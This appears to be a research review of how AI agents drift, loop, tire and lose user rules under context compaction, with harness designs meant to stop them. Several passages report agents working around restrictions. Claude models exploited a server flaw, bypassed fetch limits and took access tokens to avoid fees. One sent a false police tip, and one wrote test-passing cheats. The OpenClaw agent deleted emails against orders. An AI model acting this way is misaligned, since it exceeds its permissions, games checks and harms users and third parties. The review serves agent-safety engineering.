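### Losing the intention or losing track of its object

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) argues that "goal drift" covers at least two different failures. In commitment drift, the agent loses the intention. An agent moving customer records might stop and spend the rest of the night tidying addresses. In binding drift, the agent keeps the intention but loses track of what it refers to. It might still mean to copy the current customer table but copy last year's backup because their names are similar.

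The failures need different fixes. For commitment drift, Arjmandi stores the plan outside the model, where ordinary code tracks it. For binding drift, the harness shows the model each goal with the exact object it concerns. A reminder to "finish moving the customer table" would not help an agent that has identified the wrong table.

Arjmandi tested the distinction with agents playing puzzle games. Removing the stored plan raised the rate at which agents abandoned it from 0 to 100%, while the rate of acting on the wrong object stayed at zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the store, the software still worked out a plan and scored the agent against it, but never showed the agent that plan, so the agent had little chance of following it. The code also made it impossible for agents to act on the wrong object. The main comparison used only one game, with three runs per condition,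 and no agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

The distinction is still useful for diagnosis, but it leaves out a common failure. The models that could restate a rule while breaking it, and those that named the right goal but kept the wrong shares, had lost neither the intention nor its object. To catch this failure, a harness would need to check what the agent does as well as what it remembers.

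### Why a pause leaves the cause in place

After a pause, an agent resumes with the same history, including whatever was pulling it off course. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests this situation by having an agent resume an unsafe run with only the instruction "Continue". Nobody tells the agent that anything is wrong, so it has to abandon the unsafe course on its own before it does something prohibited.

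Changing an agent's conversation history can help even when waiting does not. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, and accuracy lasted longer when the models saw only their most recent turns. This worked because each new total depends only on the previous total and the next number. An agent moving a database, however, would lose the user's standing rules if the harness kept only the last few turns. *IHDec* (2026) reports a more selective change, replacing the model's earlier replies, which had followed a user's conflicting instructions, with clean ones. The model's obedience to its original instructions then declined less over the conversation.

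*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models rarely corrected a false claim in their own reasoning, but did so more often when the harness presented the identical claim as coming from someone else. This resembles a colleague's fresh look, although the models only got better at pointing out the error, and their final answers were no more accurate.

Changing the text is also not enough once a mistake has reached the files. A new agent with an empty context window would still find the merged customers in the database and might reasonably assume that the user wanted them merged. The programmer would have to inspect the database and correct any errors before restarting the work.

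## Whether agents have stopping signals, and how to build them

If the old database rejected the programmer's password, she might try twice more, then give up for the day or phone the database's manager. An agent may do the same, or it may search for another way in or keep sending the same password.

### What agents do when something blocks them

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

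According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives examples. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, copied the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and used the flaw to run commands. It could have told the user at any of those four steps that the tool was unavailable. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

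Training may encourage this behaviour. In *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of the report, Park (2026) explains that models learn many skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If training accidentally rewards a workaround, the model may try workarounds elsewhere. Park also notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, so a handful of striking cases is weak evidence of how often Claude works around an obstacle.

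Claude sometimes tries to stop. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside partner's mistake left it connected to the real internet. In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that the models never departed from their assigned exercises and that some tried to stop the task.

One experiment did find that repeated failure changes a model's internal activity. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Shows Claude's 'Desperation' Activation Can Trigger Test‑Passing Cheats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude an impossible programming task. As Claude kept failing, a pattern the researchers labelled "desperate" grew stronger, and Claude then wrote code that passed the tests but violated the intent of the assignment. *Your AI Cheats When You Push It Too Hard*, a blog post on the same research, identifies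 the model as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adds that strengthening a "calm" pattern reduced the cheating.

Unlike human boredom, this pattern grew stronger because the work was going wrong, as a useful stopping signal should, but it led the model to cheat. An engineer who can read a model's internal activity might have the harness end the run when the pattern becomes strong, but the experiment did not test that.

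### Agents caught in loops

Agents can also keep working without making progress. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a loop when an agent exactly repeats an earlier tool call and gets the same result. In one example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times and found the same server each time because it never marked that server as visited.

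On CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history and in 57.3% when the harness used compaction. Missing records explain part of the increase. When the researchers deleted the record of the latest call, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when they left it in. But in about a quarter of runs with compaction, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context.

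A bored person tends to choose more randomly, as Geana's students did, and that can break a routine. Randomness may help agents too. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied a model working on a puzzle with movable joints. A failed move left the puzzle unchanged, so the model received the same observation again, with nothing new to prompt a different move. Moderate noise in the observations was associated with fewer loops and more successes, although this doesn't prove that breaking the loops caused the successes.

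Some agents give up after repeating themselves, but an agent's decision to stop is useful only if the harness acts on it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model made an identical call at least three times in a row in 12.4% of its samples. It gave up in an even larger share, and repetition often seemed to be the trigger. A second model kept reusing plans that had already failed. At turn 71 it said it was giving up because its tools weren't responding and called the tool for giving up, then did both again.

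### Whether agents tire

Engineers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 started wrapping up work prematurely as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. This looked like tiredness, and they called it "context anxiety". Context resets fixed the problem, but compaction did not. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped showing this behavior, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" for that model.

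This habit is a poor safety signal because it depends on how much text the model has processed, regardless of the quality of the work. An agent that misread the date format in its first hour would carry on through most of the night and wrap up when its context window was nearly full, just as it would if every date were correct. An agent that hurries to finish instead of pausing to check may also leave the user with incomplete work that looks complete. And the habit faded from one model to the next, so nobody could rely on it.

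Newer models still stop early for other reasons. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests, a figure from Anthropic's system card for the model. The figure doesn't explain why the model quit, but a model that has run no experiment can't be reacting to a bad result.

Repetitive work can also change what a model writes. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document according to strict criteria. In half the sessions, the manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it still didn't fully meet the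 criteria.

The researchers varied three other conditions. Pay was either equal or unequal, with differences based on performance, a coin flip or a preference for a human-operated system. The manager was either respectful or curt. Some models were warned that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards, each model rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

Repeated rejection led the models to rate the system they worked in as less legitimate. The average shift was about 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. Sonnet had the largest standardised effect, with ratings falling by 0.6 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average Sonnet session with repeated rejection gave the system a lower rating than about 73% of the sessions with easy work. The standardised effect is large despite the small shift on the scale because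 Sonnet's ratings varied little between sessions. Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, while the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference.

A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether the shift could carry over to new sessions. Models wrote a two- or three-paragraph note for a future instance of themselves, and new instances read the notes before doing the easy version of the work. On average, instances that read notes from the rejected workers shifted in the same direction, even though their own work went smoothly. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions.

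Imas and his colleagues accept that the models may have been role-playing, and do not claim that they were tired or resentful. Human writing includes many accounts of pointless work under arbitrary managers, and a model trained on it may write in the voice of such a worker when its context resembles one of those accounts. The models also sometimes showed signs of recognising that they were in a study. Alternatively, they may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the evidence, since repeated, unexplained rejection of adequate work is some reason to doubt the system.

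None of these explanations makes the shift a safety signal. The manager rejected adequate work, so the shift came when the agent had made no serious error. A programmer who is fed up after six unexplained rejections may stop working, but the study surveyed the models' opinions and did not test whether they stopped, checked their work or found more mistakes.

### Limits on time, tokens and money

The simplest substitute for a stopping signal is a limit, set in the harness, on the hours, tokens, tool calls or dollars a run may use. The limit depends only on a count, so it works even when the model's output shows no sign of trouble.

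A limit on time or steps can't prevent harm that happens before the limit is reached. An agent with a 12-hour limit can still delete a table in its second minute. Step limits are also slow to end loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 steps as an example limit, which would let an agent that starts looping at step 10 waste 40 more.

A limit gives a false alarm when it cuts off work that was going well. The agent moving the customer records might reach its limit with half the tables copied, and someone would have to work out which tables had been copied. A higher limit makes this less likely but lets a stuck agent run longer. Telling the model how much of its budget remains could help it finish tidily, but Sonnet 4.5's behaviour near its context limit suggests it might also make the model rush.

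A limit must also cover every path by which the work can repeat. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 places, in 47 projects, where an agent could run indefinitely. The main frameworks for building agents already offered limits, but developers had left them out, set them badly, or put them where they did not cover the repeated path. In one project, when the model returned an empty answer, the assistant added the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tried again, with no limit on the number of retries.

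Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the scan could find only faults visible in the code. It deliberately excluded agents that have a limit but make no progress before reaching it. The 68 faults are places where a run could go on forever, and the researchers did not count how often that happened. For 65 of the faults, the likely harm was a large bill or a tied-up model service.

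### Detecting repetition and lack of progress

A detector that looks for repeated tool calls can catch a stuck agent much sooner than a limit can. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns the name and details of each tool call into a short code and compares it with the codes of the last 20 calls. This catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added the detector after they saw agents repeatedly trying to read a file that did not exist, which their existing limits had taken many more steps to catch.

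This detector compares only calls, not their results, which leads to false alarms. An agent that checks every minute whether a table has finished copying sends the same command each time but may get a different answer. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned new information, so a detector that looked only at calls would have flagged those wrongly. Comparing the results as well avoids these false alarms. But if each result includes the current time, every result will look new and the detector will miss real loops.

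A run can still succeed after a real loop. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it looped and 12% of the runs in which it didn't. Looping was therefore a strong warning sign, but if the harness had ended every run at the first loop, it would have lost 52 successes for every 48 failures it cut short. Stopping at the first loop loses more successes when the model is stronger. With the weaker Qwen3-8B, which failed 85% of its looping runs, the same rule would have lost 15 successes for every 85 failures.

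A harness can respond less drastically by blocking a repeated call and giving the model the earlier result. When Chen and colleagues tried this, Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate barely changed.

A reminder worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system that uses an open model to analyse DNA-sequencing data. When the model repeated a call, the harness told it to summarise its work. This happened 14 times in six sessions, and the loop ended after 12 of the reminders. After the other two, the agent continued until it reached its call limit, which supports using a detector and a limit together. The sample is small, and some of the 12 loops might have ended without the reminder.

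An agent can also be stuck without repeating itself, for example by trying 20 different wrong passwords. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore also recommends a progress check, which raises an alarm when the state of the work has not changed for a set number of steps. This would catch the password guessing, but it would also raise a false alarm if a careful agent spent that many steps reading the old records before changing anything.

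Repetition detectors and progress checks would both miss goal drift. If an agent deletes inactive accounts one after another, each call is different, so it wouldn't trigger a repetition detector, and each call changes the database, so it would pass a progress check.

### Rules for asking a person

Someone could instead give the agent a rule to stop and ask a person in certain cases, such as before it deletes a record or after three failed logins. The type of action triggers the stop, so the agent can stop before it does any harm.

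Such a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July, the model sent an invented tip through the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later.

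A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but a rule about destructive actions would have prevented it only if the model had judged it that way. A rule about asking when stuck would not have helped, because nothing had blocked the model. A ban on filling in web forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have kept the agent from using any search box.

Unnecessary questions can delay an agent's work. If the agent asks at two in the morning whether it may rename a column, the work may wait until someone wakes up. Frequent questions may also lead people to approve requests without reading them carefully. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an agent that cannot finish should explain what it has done, why it stopped and what would let it continue, and should save its work so that someone can resume it. That person can then deal with the problem in minutes, without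 reconstructing the night's work.

A written rule also depends on the model following it, and models sometimes break rules they can still restate. The harness can enforce some rules itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks actions for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

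After the October cases, Anthropic built more tooling, which blocked all of those cases in a test. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the cases looked like. The test doesn't show how well the tooling would handle a new workaround, or how often it would block legitimate work. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked reliably.

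### Training agents to stop when blocked

A model that stopped on its own when blocked would depend less on alarms in the harness. According to Fortune, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, but acknowledged that training alone is not enough, at least in the short term.

Training against loops has produced clearer results. Chen and colleagues collected 8,000 pairs of actions from Qwen3-8B's runs, each containing a repeated call and the first non-repeating action the model took afterwards. They trained the model to prefer the later action at the point where it had made the repeated call. Nobody had to label the right answers, because the record of each run already showed which calls were repeats.

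On CodeGym with compaction, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% after training. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, but the average number of steps per task fell from 15 to 4.7. Removing loops can't explain the whole drop in steps, because Chen and colleagues' figures imply that the untrained model took about nine steps even in runs without a loop. The trained model probably also ended some hopeless runs sooner. After similar training, the larger Qwen3-32B looped less and solved 44.8% of tasks, up from 37.7%.

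The benefit varied across other kinds of work. After training on a wider mix of tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 1.2% of web research questions, down from 22.4%, and was just as accurate. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it still looped in 83.5% of runs, and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

This training teaches a model to try something different, not to report that a task is impossible. An agent that stops retrying a rejected password and looks for a flaw in the server is no longer repeating itself, but it is still trying to get in. To train a model to stop, developers would need to include tasks that it cannot legitimately complete and reward it for saying so.

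They would also need to count the times it stops unnecessarily. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible. It correctly stops on 90% of the impossible tasks and wrongly stops on 10% of the others. It then makes 45 correct stops and 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its stops are mistakes. That many false alarms might be acceptable for an agent that can delete customer records, because an unnecessary stop loses a night's work and a missed one could lose the database. It would probably be too many for an agent that drafts summaries.

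## Compaction and context resets: the agent's version of a handoff

An agent that works through the night may fill its context window several times. Every table it opens while moving the customer records adds text to the window. When the text no longer fits, the harness has to shorten it before the model can continue. After that, the model's only record of its earlier work is the shortened text and the files, much as if a person were starting a shift after everyone from the previous one had gone home.

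### What the harness does when the window fills

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. After each of the model's replies, OpenCode checks whether the working text has reached a threshold, which most harnesses set at 90 to 95% of the context window. If it has, OpenCode sends the model the conversation and asks it to write a summary. The summary should cover what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, important technical decisions and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist". OpenCode then drops the conversation and gives the model the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions), the summary and a request to continue.

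This new text does not include the user's original message. If the user typed "delete nothing until I confirm" at 6 p.m., the model will still have that rule at midnight only if every summary since then has repeated it.

Other harnesses keep the latest messages word for word, or replace old tool results with a placeholder before summarising. Some compact much sooner. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, because models become less accurate as their context grows. Frequent compaction is slow. In the paper's timed runs, agents spent 26 to 44% of the total time waiting for summaries.

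After a context reset, the new instance starts from a handoff note instead of a summary. Anthropic used resets in an early harness for building applications. One agent broke the specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files recording the state of the work and the next steps for the following session.

Anthropic describes compaction as preserving continuity and a reset as giving the next agent a clean slate, but the difference can be small in practice. OpenCode, for example, replaces the whole conversation with a summary, so the model has no more of the original text than a new instance with a note would have. With either method, the files and the contents of the summary or note survive, but the user's exact words, the tool results and the reasons for abandoning an approach may be lost. The main advantage of a reset is that engineers can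 time it for the end of a feature and specify what the note must cover, whereas a token threshold may trigger compaction halfway through a step.

### Why Anthropic adopted resets and then dropped them

Anthropic adopted resets because models lost coherence as the context window filled and because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early. The resets made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and added delays. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly no longer finished early, so the engineer who built the harness removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The engineer thinks each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do on its own, and that such assumptions can quickly go out of date.

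This is good evidence that a stronger model can need fewer imposed breaks. But the engineer tested whether the agent could build a working application, which depends little on a user's standing rules. Opus 4.5 could have stopped needing resets without getting better at retaining those rules after a compaction.

### What summaries leave out

A model that writes a summary has to predict what the agent will need later. Chen, Pan and colleagues describe real runs in which the prediction was wrong. One agent, searching for a first name, had partly verified the right answer, Tom, but the summary listed only the two other candidates. The agent never went back to Tom and gave a wrong answer. Another agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in a second. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. About 90% of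 the failures they found were omissions, like the loss of Tom.

An agent can sometimes recover a missing fact by reopening a file, but a missing rule is harder to recover because the agent may get no cue to look for it.

Salle and colleagues measured both kinds of loss in October 2026. They gave agents long research and programming tasks and set OpenCode to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did worse when compaction started earlier. It scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens or more.

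Compaction hurt the agents' retention of rules much more than their scores. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. They had three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that is left out is unlikely to return.

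Part of this increase may come from differences between the models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6. It also compacted far more often, so the later averages probably include more of its summaries.

In runs where agents broke the rules, they started before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking the rules could even cause their loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

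### Why benchmarks hide the loss

An ordinary benchmark sets one fixed goal, has no user who adds instructions along the way, and lets the agent keep its files. After compaction, the agent can reread its code and work out what is left to do. The score depends on the finished product, so an agent can forget instructions about how to do the work and still score well. In the database task, a test might check that every customer's record arrived in the new database but not whether the agent asked before deleting the old copies.

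Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding sessions with real users and extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. If each later compaction removed the same share, about a quarter of the limits would survive three compactions. More could survive, since the limits kept the first time may be ones that models tend to keep.

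Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They inserted rules, usually in the first message, into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and tested several ways of shortening the text. On average, only 17% of the rules survived. Most of the summaries came from open models, and many of the conversations were separate chats on similar topics joined together, so a rule from the first chat may have looked out of date by the end. But when they tested 126 rules already present in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

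The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks because more than a third of the requirements in the real sessions described what to build, and summaries rarely lose those. It is fairer to compare the roughly 64% of working instructions and limits that survived in those sessions with the 17 to 29% that survived in Wang and colleagues' tests. The remaining difference may reflect the models, but the studies also used different harnesses and kinds of conversation.

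Wang and colleagues also found that rules survived better in shorter texts and when they appeared near the end. In one set of conversations, the better methods kept about 90% of rules when the text was 10,000 tokens long. That favours early compaction, but an agent that compacts earlier also does so more often, which gives a rule more chances to disappear.

### What agents do once a rule is gone

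An agent that has lost a rule will not necessarily break it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with seven models in 1,323 episodes under several conditions. In each episode, the agent received an early rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then did harmless tasks before receiving a request that would break the rule.

With the full text available, no model broke its rule. After one compaction, the share of episodes with a violation rose to 30%. It was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, but zero for GLM-5.1. Models that received no rule took the prohibited action in 47% of episodes, because it was an ordinary, helpful response to the request, so the violations after compaction did not come from hostility to the rules.

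The violations depended on whether the rule stayed in the summary. With five of the models, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 38% of the rules that were missing from it. These figures include runs in which planted text encouraged the model to omit the rule, but a recheck of 81 compaction episodes gave nearly the same result, at 0% and 40%.

Chen also tested whether the length of the text could explain the violations. GLM-5.1 broke no rules when given a long, uncompacted text, but it broke rules in 60% of episodes when given a summary that left out the rule. Restoring the rule to that summary brought violations back to zero. GLM-5.1's good record also depended on writing its own summaries. In a further set of episodes, it broke a rule 7% of the time when it had written the summary and 53% of the time when DeepSeek's model had. A company that uses a cheaper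 model to write summaries may therefore make its main agent less safe without changing that agent.

Compaction had little effect on rules the models had already learned to follow in training. Violations rose by about 50 percentage points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not reading secret keys. "Delete nothing until I confirm" is closer to a company policy, because deleting records is often a legitimate part of the job.

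The 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, and in a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the limit fell from 300 words to 15. However, most of the episodes had only one compaction, and in a test with four in a row, the violation rate reached 78%.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what else is needed for a lost rule to cause harm. They ran five models through simulated office and technical work, counting a violation only when an agent's unauthorised action took effect. When agents were able to take a prohibited action, the violation rate was 9% with the rules present and 55% with them missing. When the rules were missing but the environment offered no way to break them, there were no violations.

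One task was to restore a faulty online service. The agent could prepare to switch back to an earlier version but needed the release owner's approval to make the switch. When the summary mentioned the earlier version but not the need for approval, agents made the switch in all 25 runs. Across four such tasks, agents never broke the rules when given the full text or a summary that kept the rules, but they broke them in 87% of runs when the summary left them out.

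Ying and colleagues chose those four tasks because they had produced many violations, and they removed the rules deliberately. The 87% therefore shows what can happen after a rule is lost, not how often compaction causes harm. Their explanation of why rules get lost is still persuasive. People and models naturally describe progress as what they have done and what comes next, and a prohibition is neither, so a summary can omit every prohibition and still seem complete.

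### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The same method had worked on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. If the test inbox never triggered compaction, the earlier success was not evidence of what would happen when the context window filled.

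The public evidence for this cause is mostly Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. She had doubts about it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed something. A leftover instruction could have encouraged the agent to act, whether or not it still had her rule.

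Wang and colleagues re-created the situation to see whether compaction could cause such a deletion. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to review a mailbox and told it not to act until they said so. Their compaction prompt was consistent with the one in Yue's case. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

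Of the 100 summaries, 75 had lost the rule. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions that lost it and in 8% of those that kept it. This makes Yue's explanation plausible but cannot establish what happened in her inbox.

A lost rule also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. In Willison's description of her screenshots, Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and gave two more orders over the next two minutes, while the agent kept running deletion commands. Those orders were new, so the earlier compaction could not have removed them. The harness may not have delivered them to the model in time. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports readers' comments that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of Yue's orders contained other words. She had to end the programs on the Mac mini itself.

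Compaction is thus a likely cause of the first deletions, but a working stop command could have limited the damage. Yue's rule also existed only in the chat. Tom's Hardware notes that the rule would have survived compaction if it had been in OpenClaw's memory file, where the agent put it afterwards.

### Designing the summary or handoff note

Engineers can keep standing rules out of the summarising process. Chen had the harness store each rule separately and reinsert its exact wording after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. The stored rules did not make the agents too cautious. In a test with three models, agents completed 99% of permitted actions with the stored rules, compared with 90% when the rules appeared only in the full text.

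Restoring the rule was less effective in the inbox experiment. When Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. One reason may be that a summary can misstate the task as well as omit the rule. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. Adding "don't act until I tell you to" would then give the model conflicting instructions, and it might take "continue" as permission. A handoff should therefore include the user's original request verbatim, as well as the rules.

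A developer can put rules known in advance in the system prompt, which harnesses usually preserve. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations of rules placed there. To collect the rules that users add during a run, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list captured more than 90% of the rules. On a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

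Such a list must be kept up to date. If the user approves the deletions at midnight, "delete nothing until I confirm" no longer applies, and a harness that keeps inserting it could stop the agent from doing what the user now wants. Some rules are also hard to list because nobody stated them. The programmer may never have told the agent to leave the addresses alone, since she did not expect it to touch them.

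Saving the full conversation in a file helps less than one might expect. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where the file was, no model did significantly better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured task performance rather than rule-following, but the same problem would arise with rules because an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks for it.

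Slipstream, the system Chen, Pan and colleagues built, checks the summary before the agent relies on it. The agent keeps working with its full text while a model writes the summary in the background. Another model checks whether the summary contains the plans and facts that the agent used in the meantime, and corrects it if not. This improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and cut running time by up to 39.7%. But the check covers only a few steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding. If a ban on deletions doesn't come up during those steps, the summary could omit it and still pass the check.

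The harness could begin a note for the database task by copying in the user's request and standing rules. The agent would then list the tables it had copied, how it had checked each one, any changes beyond copying, and any unresolved questions. "I compared 200 dates with the old records" is more useful than "the dates are correct" because an agent resuming the work, like a person taking over from a colleague, needs evidence as well as conclusions. It also helps to leave out comments on how the work has felt, since notes can pass on attitudes along with facts.

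### When a fresh start removes drift

Clearing the working text can remove the cause of an agent's drift, such as a long record of its own mistakes that it keeps copying. But it may also delete the only copy of a rule that was preventing harm.

Suppose that by four in the morning the agent has merged the duplicate customers and is about to delete accounts that look inactive. The harness prompts it for a handoff note and then resets its context. The note reads "Duplicates merged. Next: remove 900 inactive accounts." The new instance starts with a fresh context window but the same mistaken goal, and it no longer has the rule against deleting anything without confirmation. The reset has made a harmful deletion more likely, because the old instance still had the rule in its context and might have followed it.

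If the harness supplies the original request and the rule, the new instance can see that the planned deletions go beyond moving the records, and that it would need the user's permission anyway. It might still follow the note. Some models in the trading experiments continued another agent's drift despite having the correct goal in their instructions. But those models also received the other agent's full history, which a reset would have removed. Either way, someone would have to undo the merges in the database.

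The evidence that compaction does harm is stronger than the evidence that a fresh start corrects drift. Four studies from 2026 measured how often rules disappear during compaction or what agents do without them, but none measured how often a fresh start corrects a drifting agent. The evidence that it does comes mainly from experiments in which researchers shortened or edited an agent's history, often in simple tasks such as keeping a running total. Until someone tests resets on agents that have actually drifted, an engineer has good reason to first make sure the standing rules survive and to treat any reduction in drift as a possible bonus.

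## Forced reflection: making an agent check its own work

A harness can add to an agent's working text instead of clearing it. At two in the morning, it might pause the database run and have the agent compare the night's work with the user's request. Whether this helps depends largely on what else the harness shows the agent at that point.

### What a reflection step involves

A harness can start a reflection step on a schedule, after a particular event, or when the agent asks for one. *OPRD* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses events. When a tool result shows a failure or work outside the task, the harness adds a reminder that the agent reads before its next decision. The harness can also inspect an action before it runs and, if the action meets a set condition, discard it, insert a reminder and have the agent choose again. This is safer for the customer records, because a reminder added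 after a deletion can't prevent it.

To check its work, the agent needs something to compare it with, such as the original request, the standing rules, a log of its actions or test results. It also needs a specific question. The agent can answer "Is everything going well?" with a simple yes, but it has to go through the changes to answer "Which of tonight's changes did the user ask for?"

The answer must be able to change what happens next, or the step only adds text. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system in which the model doing the work also reviews it. The reviewer reads the goal, the record of the run and a list of warning signs, such as repeated actions. It decides whether the agent should continue or go back to an earlier checkpoint. It also gives an urgency score, u, between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next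 review:

4 + (1 − u) × 4

An urgency of 0 puts the next review eight steps away, and an urgency of 0.75 puts it five steps away.

"Reflection" covers three activities. An agent may restate its goal and check its actions against it, to counter goal drift. It may reread its own output for faults, with no new information. Or it may replan from outside evidence, such as a failed test. In a web design experiment at Anthropic, an agent received scores and a critique after each version, then had to choose between refining its design and starting a different one. In one run, the agent was designing a page for a fictional Dutch art museum. In the tenth round, it scrapped a polished design and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through.

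### An example with and without a test

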